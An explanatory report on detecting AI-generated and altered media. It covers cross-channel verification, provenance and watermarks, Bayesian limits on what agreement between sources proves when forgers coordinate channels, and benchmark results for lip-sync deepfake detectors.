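# Can checking sources against each other keep verification ahead of synthetic media?

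## What cross-channel checks are and what they must catch

Media verification means finding out whether a photograph, video or sound recording shows what people say it shows. Newsrooms do it before they publish, and banks do a version of it before they open an account for someone they have seen only on a screen. Synthetic media, meaning images, sound or video that AI generates or alters, has made the work harder because a forger no longer needs a camera or much skill. One response is to compare the suspect file with something else instead of studying it alone. Whether this can keep verifiers ahead depends on what they compare and how much of it the forger controls.

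A cross-channel check tests whether two or more channels agree, where a channel is one source of evidence about a recording or event. Suppose someone posts a clip of an explosion in a city street, with a caption that places it in a named town that morning. The picture, the soundtrack and any metadata (stored details of time, place and device) are channels within the file. Footage from a shop's security camera, or a satellite image from the next day, would be a channel outside it. Sound travels about 340 metres in a second, so if the smoke rises 700 metres from the camera, the bang should follow the flash by about two seconds. If flash and bang coincide, somebody has probably replaced or shifted the sound, or the verifier has the distance wrong. A delay that fits is weaker evidence of authenticity than it looks, because a forger who makes both channels can make them match.

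Some checks examine only the file. Audio-visual detectors compare a voice with the lips that seem to produce it, and physical analysis compares shadows, echoes and sensor noise with what light, sound and the supposed camera would produce. Open-source investigation (OSINT) goes beyond the file, using only publicly available material and steps that others can repeat. Its main methods are geolocation and chronolocation, which use what a recording shows to work out where and when it was made. If a recording shows a blast, independent sensors such as a satellite or a seismometer may have registered it too.

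Video calls and remote identity checks need a liveness check, a test of whether a real person is in front of the camera or microphone now. An attacker can show a fake to the camera, for instance on a second screen (a presentation attack), or feed a fake signal into the software in place of the camera's (an injection attack).

Another family of checks relies on provenance, a record of where a file came from and how it has changed since. The best-known format is the C2PA manifest, a cryptographically signed record that follows the standard of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. Users see it under the name Content Credentials. A watermark is a signal hidden in the pixels or sound that a matching detector can read. A fingerprint is a short code that software computes from the content, without changing the file, and uses to look for near-copies in a database. People, and increasingly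 AI systems, then have to combine the results of these checks.

### Event, recording and claim

A verifier looking at the explosion clip may be asking whether the event happened, whether the file is a recording of it, or whether the claim attached to it is true. The answers can differ. A generated clip may be presented as footage of a real explosion, and a genuine clip from that morning may carry a caption that blames a missile for an explosion caused by a gas leak.

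On 18 November 2026 a Houthi attack on Riyadh damaged the Public Investment Fund Tower, and Reuters and other established outlets covered it. A video that appeared to show the damaged tower then spread on X. Lead Stories' *FAKE PIF Tower Video Does NOT Show Real Damage From Houthi Attack* (2026) rejected the video on three grounds: a reverse image search found no well-known outlet distributing it, a commercial detector from Hive Moderation put the likelihood that it was AI-generated at 99.4%, and Google's SynthID tool found the invisible watermark that Google's AI products leave. The watermark is the strongest evidence of the three, since detectors err and newsrooms often miss genuine clips. A viewer who checked only whether an attack had damaged the tower would have confirmed that it had and wrongly accepted the video as real.

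The opposite mistake is to dismiss an event because a file showing it is fake. During the war with Iran in early 2026, users shared "before" and "after" satellite images as proof that a strike had destroyed a radar at Al Udeid, an air base in Qatar. AAP's *Fake footage of US-Iran war floods social media* traced the "before" image to a Google Maps image of a US naval base in Bahrain and judged the "after" image to be an AI-made version of it. Yet Al Jazeera had reported that two ballistic missiles had hit Al Udeid. Such confusion adds to the liar's dividend, the benefit a person gets from dismissing real evidence as fake when fakes are common.

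Investigators can sometimes confirm that an event happened without settling whether a recording of it is authentic. In June 2025 Iranian state media circulated a video of a strike on Borhan Street in Tehran. The Reuters Institute's *AI is undermining OSINT's core assumptions. Here's how journalists should adapt*, an article by staff of the human-rights group WITNESS, describes how experts disagreed over the video's authenticity. Some matched the buildings to the map and the scene to other verified footage, and one gave coordinates for both strikes. Specialists using AI-detection tools pointed to blurred patches and to motorcycles and pedestrians that reacted oddly to the blast. Nobody disputed that the strikes had happened. The map work was good evidence that a strike had hit that street, but much weaker evidence that the video was unaltered. The same problem led major newsrooms to validate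 a fabricated video of Israel's real strike on Evin prison.

### Four kinds of deception

Most visual deception online still needs no AI. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026) classifies about 150,000 posts on X that volunteers had marked as misleading through Community Notes, the platform's crowdsourced fact-checking system. Of the videos, 75.6% were genuine footage in a misleading context, 12.8% were AI-generated and 9.3% were edited. Of the still images, 60.2% were miscaptioned, 23.3% were edited and 16.3% were AI-generated. The data cover several years in which the volume of AI-generated material was rising, so its current share is probably higher. They also exclude any fakes the volunteers failed to spot.

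The easiest trick is to put a new caption on old footage. In November 2026 a clip of red lights racing across the sky circulated as footage of a suspected drone incident on the 13th at RAF Lakenheath, a US air base in England. Full Fact's *Video of red lights in the sky predates suspected drone incident* (2026) found that the clip had been online since at least 31 May. A detector that looks for generated pixels can't catch this kind of fake, because the mismatch is between the caption and the picture. *Exposing Cross-Modal Consistency for Fake News Detection in Short-Form Videos* (2026) measured how well text, sound and picture agreed in two datasets of short news videos. In the fakes, text and sound agreed very closely, but agreement between text and picture collapsed. Sound and picture agreed well in both real and fake videos. The choice of channels therefore matters a good deal, because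 comparing sound with picture would have missed fakes that comparing text with picture caught.

Real footage that has been partly altered is harder to catch, because most of it passes the checks. The official account of Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, posted a 72-second video in which he appeared to urge Iranians, in Farsi, to overthrow their government. The European Broadcasting Union's *AI on the frontlines* reports that fact-checkers at VerificaRTVE found that the picture was real and the voice AI-generated, with some errors in the lip-sync. Checking the location or shadows would not have exposed it. The check has to examine where the altered part meets the original, and if a forger removes one banner from a genuine crowd scene, that area may be only a few hundred pixels wide.

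A wholly generated clip gives an investigator more to check than an altered one, because every building, shadow and passer-by is invented and may contradict the real street. It also takes almost no effort to make. The WITNESS staff typed one sentence into a generator made by the company Runway and got grainy night footage of a "Gaza border" with a timestamp overlay. Investigators cannot always tell afterwards whether footage was altered or wholly generated. SynthID's result for the Riyadh tower was "made or edited with Google AI", which covers both.

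A coordinated fake is a set of fakes across several channels that a forger has made consistent with each other. For the street explosion, the set might include the original clip, a second angle from a supposed neighbour and a satellite image with a scorch mark in the right place. The public record contains mostly partial examples. One widely shared compilation had four supposed security-camera clips of Israeli missiles hitting Iranian bases in June 2025; experts told Full Fact that three were most likely AI-made and one was probably real. The clips shared a theme but did not show the same event from different angles, so a viewer had little to cross-check. Forgers have also faked satellite images. DW examined one that was probably made by adding AI-generated fire to a real satellite picture, and a fake "before and after" pair of an American radar in Qatar that drew over 950,000 views for the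 *Tehran Times*.

### What generators can do in late 2026

Video models now generate speech and picture together in one pass. OpenAI's Sora 2 offered synchronised dialogue in September 2025, and the feature was common by the time the company withdrew the product in April 2026. gen-ai.news' *Best AI Video Generation Models in 2026* (2026) describes built-in sound as a baseline expectation and 15 to 30 seconds as the standard clip length. Kling 4.0, released in October, matches lip movements to speech in several languages. According to Faisal's *Sand.ai's MAGI-2 Makes 30 Seconds of 1080p Video With Sound* (2026), MAGI-2, which the Beijing company Sand.ai launched in late November, produces up to 30 seconds of high-definition video with dialogue, footsteps, room tone and music. Reviewers still found errors, including a character that nobody had requested.

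These models also start from real material. MAGI-2 tied for first place on a leaderboard for turning still images into video, so a forger could reasonably start with one photograph of a real street. Google's Gemini Omni models accept images, video, text and voice samples together, and edit a user's own footage in response to plain-language requests. A demonstration in Google's *Introducing Gemini Omni* moves a filmed violinist into a new setting, then shifts the camera to look over the player's shoulder. At launch Google withheld the ability to edit speech in existing videos, and it watermarks all Omni output with SynthID. Such safeguards depend on the company that runs the model. At least one of the three top-rated video models in November had open weights, so anyone can download it and run it without them.

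Consistency from shot to shot has improved too, though much of the evidence comes from vendors. *Google announces Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (Oberoi, 2026) quotes Google's promise that characters, props and surroundings stay the same across camera moves and extended clips. Research systems such as *SyncVid* (Farhad G., 2026) go further. SyncVid starts from a single video of a moving scene and generates synchronised videos of it from other viewpoints. Video generators of this type refine random noise into a picture. SyncVid first reconstructs the scene in three dimensions over time, attaches the noise to points in that reconstruction, and renders the noise as each virtual camera would see it, so every view starts from matching noise. Farhad G. reports better picture quality and better agreement between views. The system can therefore supply a second camera angle, which verifiers ask for when they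 doubt the first, though its output is some way from fooling an investigator who checks it against a map.

Generated video is still weak on length and physics. *Joint and Cross-Modal Video-Audio Generation and Editing* (2026), a survey of models that make sound and picture together, lists coherence over minutes as unsolved, because errors accumulate and faces and scenes drift. It adds that a clip can be in perfect sync and still physically wrong, with a sound that does not suit the material or the force of the impact. According to the WITNESS article, models could not yet copy a real location well enough to survive rigorous scrutiny, but the article was written when Veo 3 and Sora 2 were the new releases, and it described this limit as probably temporary.

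### What "ahead" means

"Ahead" can mean several things, and a check may be ahead in one sense and behind in another. Three measures make the word testable.

**A check's error rates must hold on generators newer than the check.** The errors that matter are missed fakes and false alarms, which are real recordings judged fake. Researchers often summarise a detector by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random fake as more suspicious than a random real item; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For a single verdict, the likelihood ratio is more useful. It is how many times more probable a test result is if the recording is real than if it is fake. Chrysidis and colleagues ran six AI systems on about 21,700 images from X, half of them AI-generated. The most accurate, GPT-5-mini, flagged 55% of the fakes and 15% of the real images. It therefore passed 85% of real images and 45% of fakes, which gives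 a pass a likelihood ratio of 85/45, or about 1.9, so a pass is only weak evidence that an image is real.

The decline in detection over time is more worrying than the average. RINE, a specialised detector, caught 74.7% of the fakes from early 2023 and 39.3% of those from late 2025, while false alarms stayed roughly level across the systems tested. These were single-channel tests of still images, so they do not show that comparisons between channels decay in the same way. But a detector's score on last year's fakes is weak evidence of how well it will detect new ones. Rules of thumb go out of date even faster. In March 2026 PolitiFact advised readers that a clip of about eight seconds might be AI, since some generators could make nothing longer, but by November that limit no longer applied.

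**The verdict must arrive before people act.** The deadline depends on the use: a court may have months, while an employee on a call with a supposed finance director has perhaps a minute. In the Chrysidis data from X, the median time to a first Community Note was 11.3 hours for AI-generated videos and 9.1 hours for miscaptioned ones. The system is less effective than these times suggest, because a note appears under the post only after enough raters who usually disagree have found it helpful, and only about 36% of the AI-generated videos had a note that reached any consensus. A correct verdict the next day may still help historians and prosecutors, but it comes too late for people who have already shared the clip.

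**A good check takes more money and effort for a forger to pass than for a verifier to run.** Generation is cheap and getting cheaper. A 30-second MAGI-2 clip costs $2.40, and *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (Nangia, 2026) announced a 30% price cut for Google's model. *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (Gazis, Karypidis and colleagues, 2026) makes the general claim that generating a fake costs less than thoroughly authenticating a file. A forger can buy a clip of an exploding street for $2.40, but showing the right street, with the right shadows for the hour and a second view that matches, takes reference pictures, many discarded attempts and some knowledge of what the verifier will look at.

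Verifiers must also check genuine files. If one incoming clip in fifty is fake, a newsroom must check fifty clips, on average, to find each fake. At an hour of expert time per clip, that is more than a week of work per fake.

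## How much agreement between channels proves

Every extra check takes a verifier time, so it matters how much each one adds. A clip that has passed three checks is usually better supported than a clip that has passed one, but the gain can be very large or zero, depending on whether one forger could have arranged all three passes. We can calculate the difference exactly with elementary probability.

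### How likelihood ratios multiply

Suppose a verifier runs a check on the clip of the street explosion, and the check passes 95% of real clips and 10% of ordinary fakes (these figures are invented). Under Bayes' rule, a pass multiplies the odds that the clip is real by the likelihood ratio, which is 95/10, or 9.5. Even odds would become 9.5 to 1, a probability of about 90%.

Passing a second check multiplies the odds again, this time by the share of real clips passing the first check that also pass the second, divided by the same share for fakes. This equals the second check's ordinary ratio only if the checks are independent given the truth, meaning that among real clips, passing one check doesn't change the chance of passing the other, and the same holds among fakes. If three checks are independent in this way, 85.7% of real clips pass all three and only 0.1% of fakes do. The combined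 ratio is 9.5 × 9.5 × 9.5, or about 857, which raises the probability that the clip is real from 50% to 99.9%.

Three good checks can be independent given the truth and still give strongly correlated results across a mixed pile of clips, because real clips tend to pass all of them. Olsson (2002), in *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?*, explains this with two witnesses to a robbery who have never met. Hearing the first makes us expect the second to agree, because the first testimony makes the reported fact more probable. The testimonies are independent only if no link remains between them once we hold the fact fixed. For fakes, this means that a fake that passes one check must be no likelier than other fakes to pass the next, a condition that a competent forger deliberately breaks.

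### When one forger controls several channels

Suppose that a share q of all fakes are coordinated well enough to pass every check, while the rest pass each check 10% of the time, independently. The share of fakes that pass all of n checks is then q + (1 − q) × 0.1ⁿ, and the combined ratio is

0.95ⁿ / (q + (1 − q) × 0.1ⁿ)

The top of this fraction can't exceed 1 and the bottom can't fall below q. The combined ratio therefore can't exceed 1/q, however many checks the verifier adds. If one fake in fifty passes everything, agreement can never multiply the odds by more than fifty. For three checks the figures are:

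| Share of fakes that pass everything (q) | Combined ratio | Limit, 1/q | Probability real, from even odds | Probability real, if one such clip in ten is real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 857 | none | 99.9% | 99.0% |
| 2% | 41 | 50 | 97.6% | 82% |
| 20% | 4.3 | 5 | 81% | 32% |

The last column applies to a verifier who has good reason to distrust a whole class of material, such as spectacular war footage from anonymous accounts. In that column, a clip can pass three checks and still be more likely fake than real.

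When q is 20%, adding a fourth check that the forger also controls lowers the ratio slightly, from 4.3 to about 4.1. Nearly all the fakes that passed the first three checks were coordinated and pass the fourth too, while the fourth check rejects another 5% of the real clips. A fourth check that catches coordinated fakes as often as ordinary ones multiplies the ratio by the full 9.5, to about 41, which is the same improvement as reducing q from 20% to 2%.

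The same ceiling appears in engineering. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) analyses a test that cryptographic software uses to check whether a number is prime. Each round catches a non-prime at least three times in four, so k rounds should let through at most 4⁻ᵏ of them. But a stray memory error can make the program accept every number. If that error has probability p, the false acceptance rate is 4⁻ᵏ(1 − p) + p, the same formula as for the forger, with a hardware fault in place of the forger. The rate never falls below p, no matter how many rounds the program runs.

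Their model of police line-ups assumes that a few are so badly run that witnesses pick the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not. If 1% of line-ups have this fault and the suspect is initially as likely to be guilty as innocent, no number of unanimous witnesses can raise the probability of guilt to 95%. If only one line-up in ten thousand has it, ten agreeing witnesses are still weaker evidence than three. Gunn and colleagues caution that the figures depend heavily on how the bias is distributed, and their all-or-nothing version is a simplification. But the reason for the effect is simple. In the experiment that supplied their error rates, 48% of witnesses failed to pick out a culprit who was present, so a long unbroken run of identifications suggests that something other than memory produced it.

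### Why a failed check is not the opposite of a pass

Each of the three checks in the example raises a false alarm on 5% of real clips. If the false alarms are independent, 14% of real clips fail at least one check, and with ten such checks 40% would. If heavy compression triggers all three checks at once, the false alarms fall on the same clips, so fewer real clips fail, though never less than 5%.

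If one in 50 clips sent to a newsroom is fake, about seven of the 49 real clips will fail a check. The fake will almost certainly fail one too, unless it is coordinated. A clip that fails a check is therefore about seven times as likely to be real as fake. An editor who rejects every such clip may discard the only footage of a crime and make it easier for people to dismiss real evidence as fake, an advantage known as the liar's dividend.

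Even a clip that fails one check and passes two is probably real. Real clips produce that result 13.5% of the time and ordinary fakes 2.7%, a ratio of about 5. If 20% of fakes are coordinated, the ratio rises to 6.3, higher than the 4.3 for a clip that passes everything. One failed check is then mildly reassuring, because coordinated fakes in this model pass every check. Gunn and colleagues cite a precedent from the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Judea, which acquitted a defendant whom its judges condemned unanimously. Newsrooms should not adopt a rule of trusting a clip more because it fails one check, since a forger who heard of the rule would leave in a flaw.

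The model also gives all failures equal weight, although some are much stronger evidence of a fake than others. A failure that occurs in 5% of real clips and 90% of ordinary fakes multiplies the odds that a clip is fake by 18. A stronger contradiction would be if the explosion clip showed a building that was demolished a year before the alleged date. If that kind of contradiction occurs in one in 10,000 correctly described real clips and one in ten fakes, it multiplies the odds by 1,000 and outweighs any number of passes. The 1/q limit does not apply, because the forger has visibly failed on this channel. The strength of a disagreement as evidence is limited instead by the possible innocent explanations, such as a wrong camera clock, a re-encoded soundtrack or a mistake by the verifier. Verifiers can investigate these one at a time, but they can't examine the skill of a forger who has left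 no trace.

A disagreement between channels also doesn't show which one is wrong. If a distant flash and its bang coincide in a video, either the picture or the sound could be wrong. The same is true when a signed record and a watermark in one file contradict each other.

One way to reduce false alarms is to accept clips that pass at least two of three checks, rather than all three. This lowers the share of real clips rejected from 14% to 0.7% but raises the share of ordinary fakes accepted from 0.1% to 2.8%. Coordinated fakes pass under either rule, so if they make up 20% of fakes, the share of all fakes accepted rises from 20.1% to 22.2%. Requiring all three checks is therefore a reasonable policy only against careless forgers.

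### The argument over agreeing witnesses

Philosophers have argued for decades about whether agreement among weak sources can justify belief. Coherentists hold that a belief is justified by fitting with other beliefs, and some cite court testimony as their model. C. I. Lewis gave the classic statement in *An Analysis of Knowledge and Valuation* (1946), in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* quotes. Lewis considers unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story. Each report alone may be weak evidence, but there are so many possible false stories that liars would hardly ever hit on the same one. Lewis compares such a coincidence to drawing the only white marble from a huge number of marbles several times in a row.

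If two liars each pick at random from a thousand stories, their stories will match one time in a thousand. *Relative plausibility versus probabilism* (2026), a paper on proof in court, concludes that a judge should therefore assess two such testimonies jointly, asking how probable the pair is if the defendant is guilty and how probable it is if the defendant is innocent. Agreement is stronger evidence when the shared story is more unusual. Two clips that both show an explosion share only what any forger would include. If both also show a blue van braking two seconds before the flash, they share a detail that two separate forgers would be unlikely to invent. But if a single forger made both clips, the chance of a match rises from one in a thousand to near certainty, and the shared van is no evidence that the clips are genuine. If agreement counted regardless of its origin, reporters who "fudged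 their stories into agreement" would be serving the truth, an idea that Lewis rejected and Olsson calls absurd.

Lewis also held that each witness must have at least a little credibility to begin with. Laurence BonJour disagreed, arguing in 1985 that independence is enough, because truth is the only explanation for a sufficiently striking agreement. Olsson proved BonJour wrong, given the standard definition of independence. A worthless report leaves the probability of the claim unchanged, so its likelihood ratio is 1. Independent reports combine by multiplying their ratios, so any number of worthless reports still gives a ratio of 1. For example, a detector that passes 85% of real clips and 85% of fakes provides no evidence about whether a clip is real, and neither do ten such independent detectors that agree.

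Olsson points out that a well-made novel can be more coherent than reality. Olsson, and separately Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, later proved that no general measure of coherence guarantees that the more coherent of two sets of reports is the more probable, even when the sources are independent and fairly reliable. A patient forger can make a set of files more consistent than the records of a real event, whose witnesses have slow clocks and bad viewing angles.

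In *Solving the Riddle of Coherence* (2003), Bovens and Hartmann argue that a story's coherence is a reason to believe it, other things being equal. In their model, confidence in a story depends on how probable it was beforehand, how reliable the sources are and how well the reports fit together. When n equally reliable sources report the same thing, the probability that it is true is a / (a + (1 − a)xⁿ), where a is the probability beforehand and x is the chance that a source would report it if it were false, divided by the chance that the source would report it if it were true. As long as x is below 1, the probability approaches 1 as more sources agree.

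In *Why Coherence Matters*, Hartmann and Trpin (2023) defend coherence as probably the best available guide to truth when more direct evidence is lacking, as it is for many verifiers. Other defenders of coherence dispute the proof against BonJour. Michael Huemer, who published the first version in 1997, later rejected its definitions of independence and of a worthless report. Ted Poston argues that the result is an artefact of probability theory and does not apply to a rival account of coherence based on explanation.

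The defenders are right about honest sources in media verification. Their formula is the multiplication rule from the start of this section in another notation, and it explains why three mediocre phone videos from strangers can establish an event that none of them could establish alone. But Bovens and Hartmann, like Hartmann and Trpin, assume that the sources are independent, and a coordinated fake violates that assumption. Whether agreement is evidence therefore depends on where the channels came from, which comparing their contents will not reveal.

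### Separately built checks can fail together

Checks can also fail together when no forger is involved. The best-known evidence comes from N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately, run all the versions at once and accept the majority's answer. The method would be very reliable if the versions failed independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They asked 27 students at two universities to each write a program from the same specification, without discussing it. The program had to decide from simulated radar readings whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version had to pass a different set of 200 tests before Knight and Leveson ran them all on the same million random cases.

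Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, and six of those never failed. Yet two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, when independent failures would have produced about 127, according to the calculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). In two of the cases, eight programs failed at once. The faults behind these failures came from both universities and were fairly subtle. Several students, for instance, tested whether three points lie on a line by looking for an angle of zero, and forgot that 180 degrees also makes a line. The students had found the same parts of the problem hard, without copying from each other. Knight and Leveson cautioned that their result came from one small program, and concluded only that the method may be less reliable than the theory predicts.

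AI-written programs also tend to fail on the same cases. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original specification to AI coding agents from several companies and obtained 48 working programs in three programming languages. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million cases, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent, mostly because many agents had used the wrong circle in the same geometric calculation. Voting among three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) found a smaller benefit across 224 programming problems. Voting among three versions achieved 43% of the improvement that independence would have allowed, and less than 30% when one model had written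 all three.

Detectors of synthetic media are also programs, and two trained on the same collection of fakes probably share blind spots. This can make passing both much weaker evidence that a clip is real. Suppose that two checks each miss 10% of fakes. If the misses are independent, 1% of fakes pass both checks and a double pass has a ratio of about 90. If 5% pass both, the ratio is 18. If the checks always miss the same fakes, the ratio is 9, slightly worse than for a single check. The programming experiments understate the risk in one respect, because nobody was choosing inputs to make the programs fail. A forger with access to the detectors can keep generating clips until one passes all of them.

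Testing can't easily settle how small q is. To be 95% confident that fewer than one fake in a thousand gets past every check, a tester must try about 3,000 fakes representative of what forgers will send, and catch every one. Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming that failures are independent at the very low failure rates such software requires. Verifiers also have to contend with q rising whenever forgers improve. They are better off choosing channels that a forger would have trouble reaching than trying to prove that nothing gets past the ones they have.

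### What makes channels independent

Bovens and Hartmann list two requirements for independent sources, using a murder as an example. One witness reports a butler's jacket, another a kitchen knife, and a third an affair between the butler and the victim's wife. The combined story is weak evidence if the witnesses conferred, and equally weak if all three saw only the jacket and two of them inferred the rest. The second requirement is easy to overlook in verification. Two analysts who match the same clip to the same map count as one channel, even if they have never met, because both rely on the same pixels. Copies fail both requirements. Olsson cites a proof by Alvin Goldman that witnesses who only repeat another's statement add nothing to its probability, and the same applies to a thousand accounts that repost a video.

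Separate ownership is the most direct protection against a forger coordinating the sources. Whoever has the explosion clip can replace both its picture and its sound, but to alter a shop's security footage, they would have to break into the shop's system or recruit the owner. Separate accounts are much weaker evidence of separate owners, since a forger can invent a neighbour and fake the neighbour's video too.

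Comparing sources that record different physical effects protects against shared error as well as fraud. If someone stages a fireball with petrol, unaltered footage from two cameras will match. A seismometer measures ground movement, and might register far less than it would for a real bomb that looked the same size. To make all three records match, a forger has to understand explosions as well as video.

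Nobody can alter an archived satellite image or a published instrument log once other people hold copies of it, so a record fixed before the forger started work cannot be part of the fake. But the forger may still be able to copy details from it, such as the layout of a street from an old map. The strongest channel is a record that the forger could neither change nor consult while making the fake, such as security footage that a shop has shown to nobody. The time of posting is therefore evidence too. Suppose a clip of an explosion matches the scorch marks in a satellite picture. A forger who posted the clip the day before the picture was published would have had to guess the marks, but one who posted it a week later could have copied them.

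## Whether the voice matches the face

The sound and picture of a single video are weak confirmation of each other, because whoever has the file can replace both. But almost every clip of a person talking contains both, so a verifier can compare them without finding any other evidence. Forgers also often make the sound and picture with separate tools, cloning a voice first and then redrawing the mouth to fit it. In real speech, the mouth's movements and the sound are physically linked. A speaker closes the lips for a "b" and rounds them for an "oo". A redrawn mouth has to match the sound in the same way, and audio-visual detectors look for moments when it doesn't.

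### How a detector compares them

*Lip-Focused Audio-Visual Consistency Detects Speech-Content Manipulation beyond Coarse Synchronization* (Zong, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector called C-MIND. It uses facial landmarks to bring the head into a standard position, then crops the mouth from each frame of a two-second clip, at 25 frames a second, as a greyscale square of 96 by 96 pixels. One neural network turns the mouth movement around each moment into a vector, which is a list of numbers. Another does the same for the sound, starting from its strength in 80 frequency bands every hundredth of a second.

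The two networks produce vectors at different rates and of different lengths, so C-MIND adjusts them until every moment t has a sound vector aₜ and a mouth vector vₜ of equal length. It then combines them into an interaction vector:

cₜ = [aₜ ; vₜ ; aₜ ⊙ vₜ ; |aₜ − vₜ|]

The semicolons join the four parts into one long list, and ⊙ multiplies the vectors entry by entry. If aₜ is (2, 0) and vₜ is (2, 1), the products are (4, 0) and the absolute differences are (0, 1). The products represent agreement between sound and mouth, and the differences represent disagreement. Because the list also contains the two original vectors, the detector can pick up flaws in one track alone, so C-MIND tests more than agreement.

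C-MIND then pools the interaction vectors for all moments into one fixed-length vector. A small network converts this vector into a probability that someone has manipulated the clip, and C-MIND flags the clip if the probability exceeds a threshold chosen beforehand using other videos.

A detector has to compare the audio and video before averaging either one over the whole clip, because a mismatch may last only a few frames and averaging hides it. When Zong and colleagues averaged each track first and compared only the summaries, mean accuracy fell to 54%, and the detector caught about 6% of clips in which someone had only swapped the soundtrack. Using the whole face instead of the mouth reduced accuracy almost as much, to 56%.

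### From SyncNet to SyncSpeech

Older checks tested only whether the lips and the sound lined up in time. The best known is SyncNet, which Joon Son Chung and Andrew Zisserman published in 2017. It slides the sound against the picture and finds the offset where they fit best. This exposes a carelessly replaced soundtrack, but the developers of lip-sync tools soon began to train their generators to score well on this kind of test. Raza, Hafez and colleagues (2026), in *MOZAIC*, even used SyncNet as a quality check for fakes, screening out badly synchronised clips from a collection they were building.

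Zong and colleagues built a benchmark, SyncSpeech, to test whether fakes can still be detected once the timing is right. They took real videos of talks and replaced the speech, either with another person's voice or with different words from the same speaker. They left the picture unchanged in half of the fakes and redrew the mouth in the other half with Wav2Lip, a lip-sync tool from 2020. The same-speaker fakes matter most, because a detector can't catch them by checking whether the voice suits the face. The main test has 320 real clips and 1,280 fakes.

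C-MIND's accuracy averaged 95.8% over the five kinds of clip. It accepted 99.1% of the real clips and caught 93.4% of the hardest fakes, which combined the same speaker's voice with a redrawn mouth. Ten volunteers caught most of the plain soundtrack swaps but only 35% to 37% of the Wav2Lip fakes.

C-MIND did worse on Video-Retalking, a lip-sync tool whose fakes were not in its training data, catching 519 of 627 fakes (82.8%). SyncNet caught 80.2% of the same fakes but passed only 25.6% of the real clips, so its verdicts did little to separate real clips from fakes. A real clip is about 17 times as likely to pass C-MIND as a Wav2Lip fake, and just under 6 times as likely as a Video-Retalking fake. Even the lower ratio is useful. However, Video-Retalking dates from 2022 and the study did not test compressed video, so C-MIND would probably do worse on a clip made with a current tool and posted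 on social media.

### Learning from real video alone

A detector that trains on fakes tends to learn the habits of the tools that made them. An alternative is to train only on real video, learn how lips and sound normally go together, and flag whatever deviates. In *SAVe* (2026), Shahzad, Hashmi and colleagues use a version of this method in which a network gives every pairing of a sound aᵢ and a mouth frame vⱼ a score s. The probability it assigns to the correct frame is

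p(vᵢ | aᵢ) = exp s(aᵢ, vᵢ) / Σⱼ exp s(aᵢ, vⱼ)

where the sum covers the frames close to moment i, including the correct one. Training on real speech raises this probability. Suppose that the correct frame scores 3 and four neighbours score 1 each: the network gives the correct frame a probability of 65%. If all five score the same, it gives 20%, which is no better than guessing. A clip in which the probability stays low is suspicious. Comparing the tracks this way can help with fakes that leave the picture untouched. When the only fake part was a cloned voice, the picture-only parts of SAVe had an AUC between 0.46 and 0.53.

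The method relies on lips and sound matching less well in fakes than in real video, and it can fail badly when they don't. *Generalizing Video DeepFake Detection by Self-generated Audio-visual Pseudo-fakes* (Wei, 2026) reports that AVH-Align, a 2025 detector of this type, had an AUC of 0.946 on FakeAVCeleb, a collection of older fakes, but 0.285 on talking heads from diffusion models, which make pictures by refining random noise. On the talking heads, it usually ranked the real clips as more suspicious than the fakes.

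Wei's remedy is to train a detector to tell real videos from slightly damaged copies. The method, AVPF, shifts the face by two frames for about a second, shifts the sound by 20 to 50 milliseconds, or replaces a moment with a similar one from elsewhere in the clip. These errors are small enough to resemble those of a good forgery. AVPF raised the AUC on the diffusion-made heads to 0.778, much better but still far from reliable.

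### When the original voice stays

In *BabelFake*, Segna, Tschesche and Rohrbach (2026) provide a broader test with newer tools. They recruited 496 people who consented to having deepfakes made of them and who recorded themselves at home in English, German, French, Italian or Spanish. They made the fakes by combining 11 video methods, most of them from 2025 or 2026, with 4 voice-cloning engines. The collection has about 399,000 clips, of which about 20,000 are real.

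Detectors that had not trained on the collection did much worse than on older benchmarks. The best, a synchrony-based system called SpeechForensics, had an overall AUC of 0.80, compared with the 0.988 that Wei lists for it on FakeAVCeleb. Its AUC was 0.81 for white speakers and 0.75 for everyone else. The version of AVH-Align not trained on fakes fell to 0.185, possibly because home webcams record sound and picture slightly out of step, while generators align them closely.

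For five of the video methods, Segna and colleagues made some fakes with a cloned voice and others with the original voice. The table gives the AUC for each.

| Video method | SpeechForensics, cloned voice | SpeechForensics, original voice | Picture-only average, cloned voice | Picture-only average, original voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonaLive | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| AvatarForcing | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.68 |
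| MuseTalk | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| LatentSync | 0.82 | 0.49 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| KeySync | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.56 |

SpeechForensics did worse on all five methods when the original voice was kept, and it performed at or below chance on LatentSync and KeySync. This is partly because those two methods redraw the lips to match a soundtrack, and the lips in the source video already matched the original one, so redrawing them introduces fewer errors. Detectors that also look for traces of synthetic speech can't find any, because the speech is real.

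The picture also seems to improve when the generator uses the original voice instead of a cloned one. Detectors that analyze only the video did worse with the original voice on four of the five methods, so the loss of a mismatch between voice and face cannot be the whole explanation. Segna and colleagues suggest that driving the generator with a cloned voice lowers the quality of the video. But a version of AVH-Align trained on FakeAVCeleb did better with the original voice on four of the five methods.

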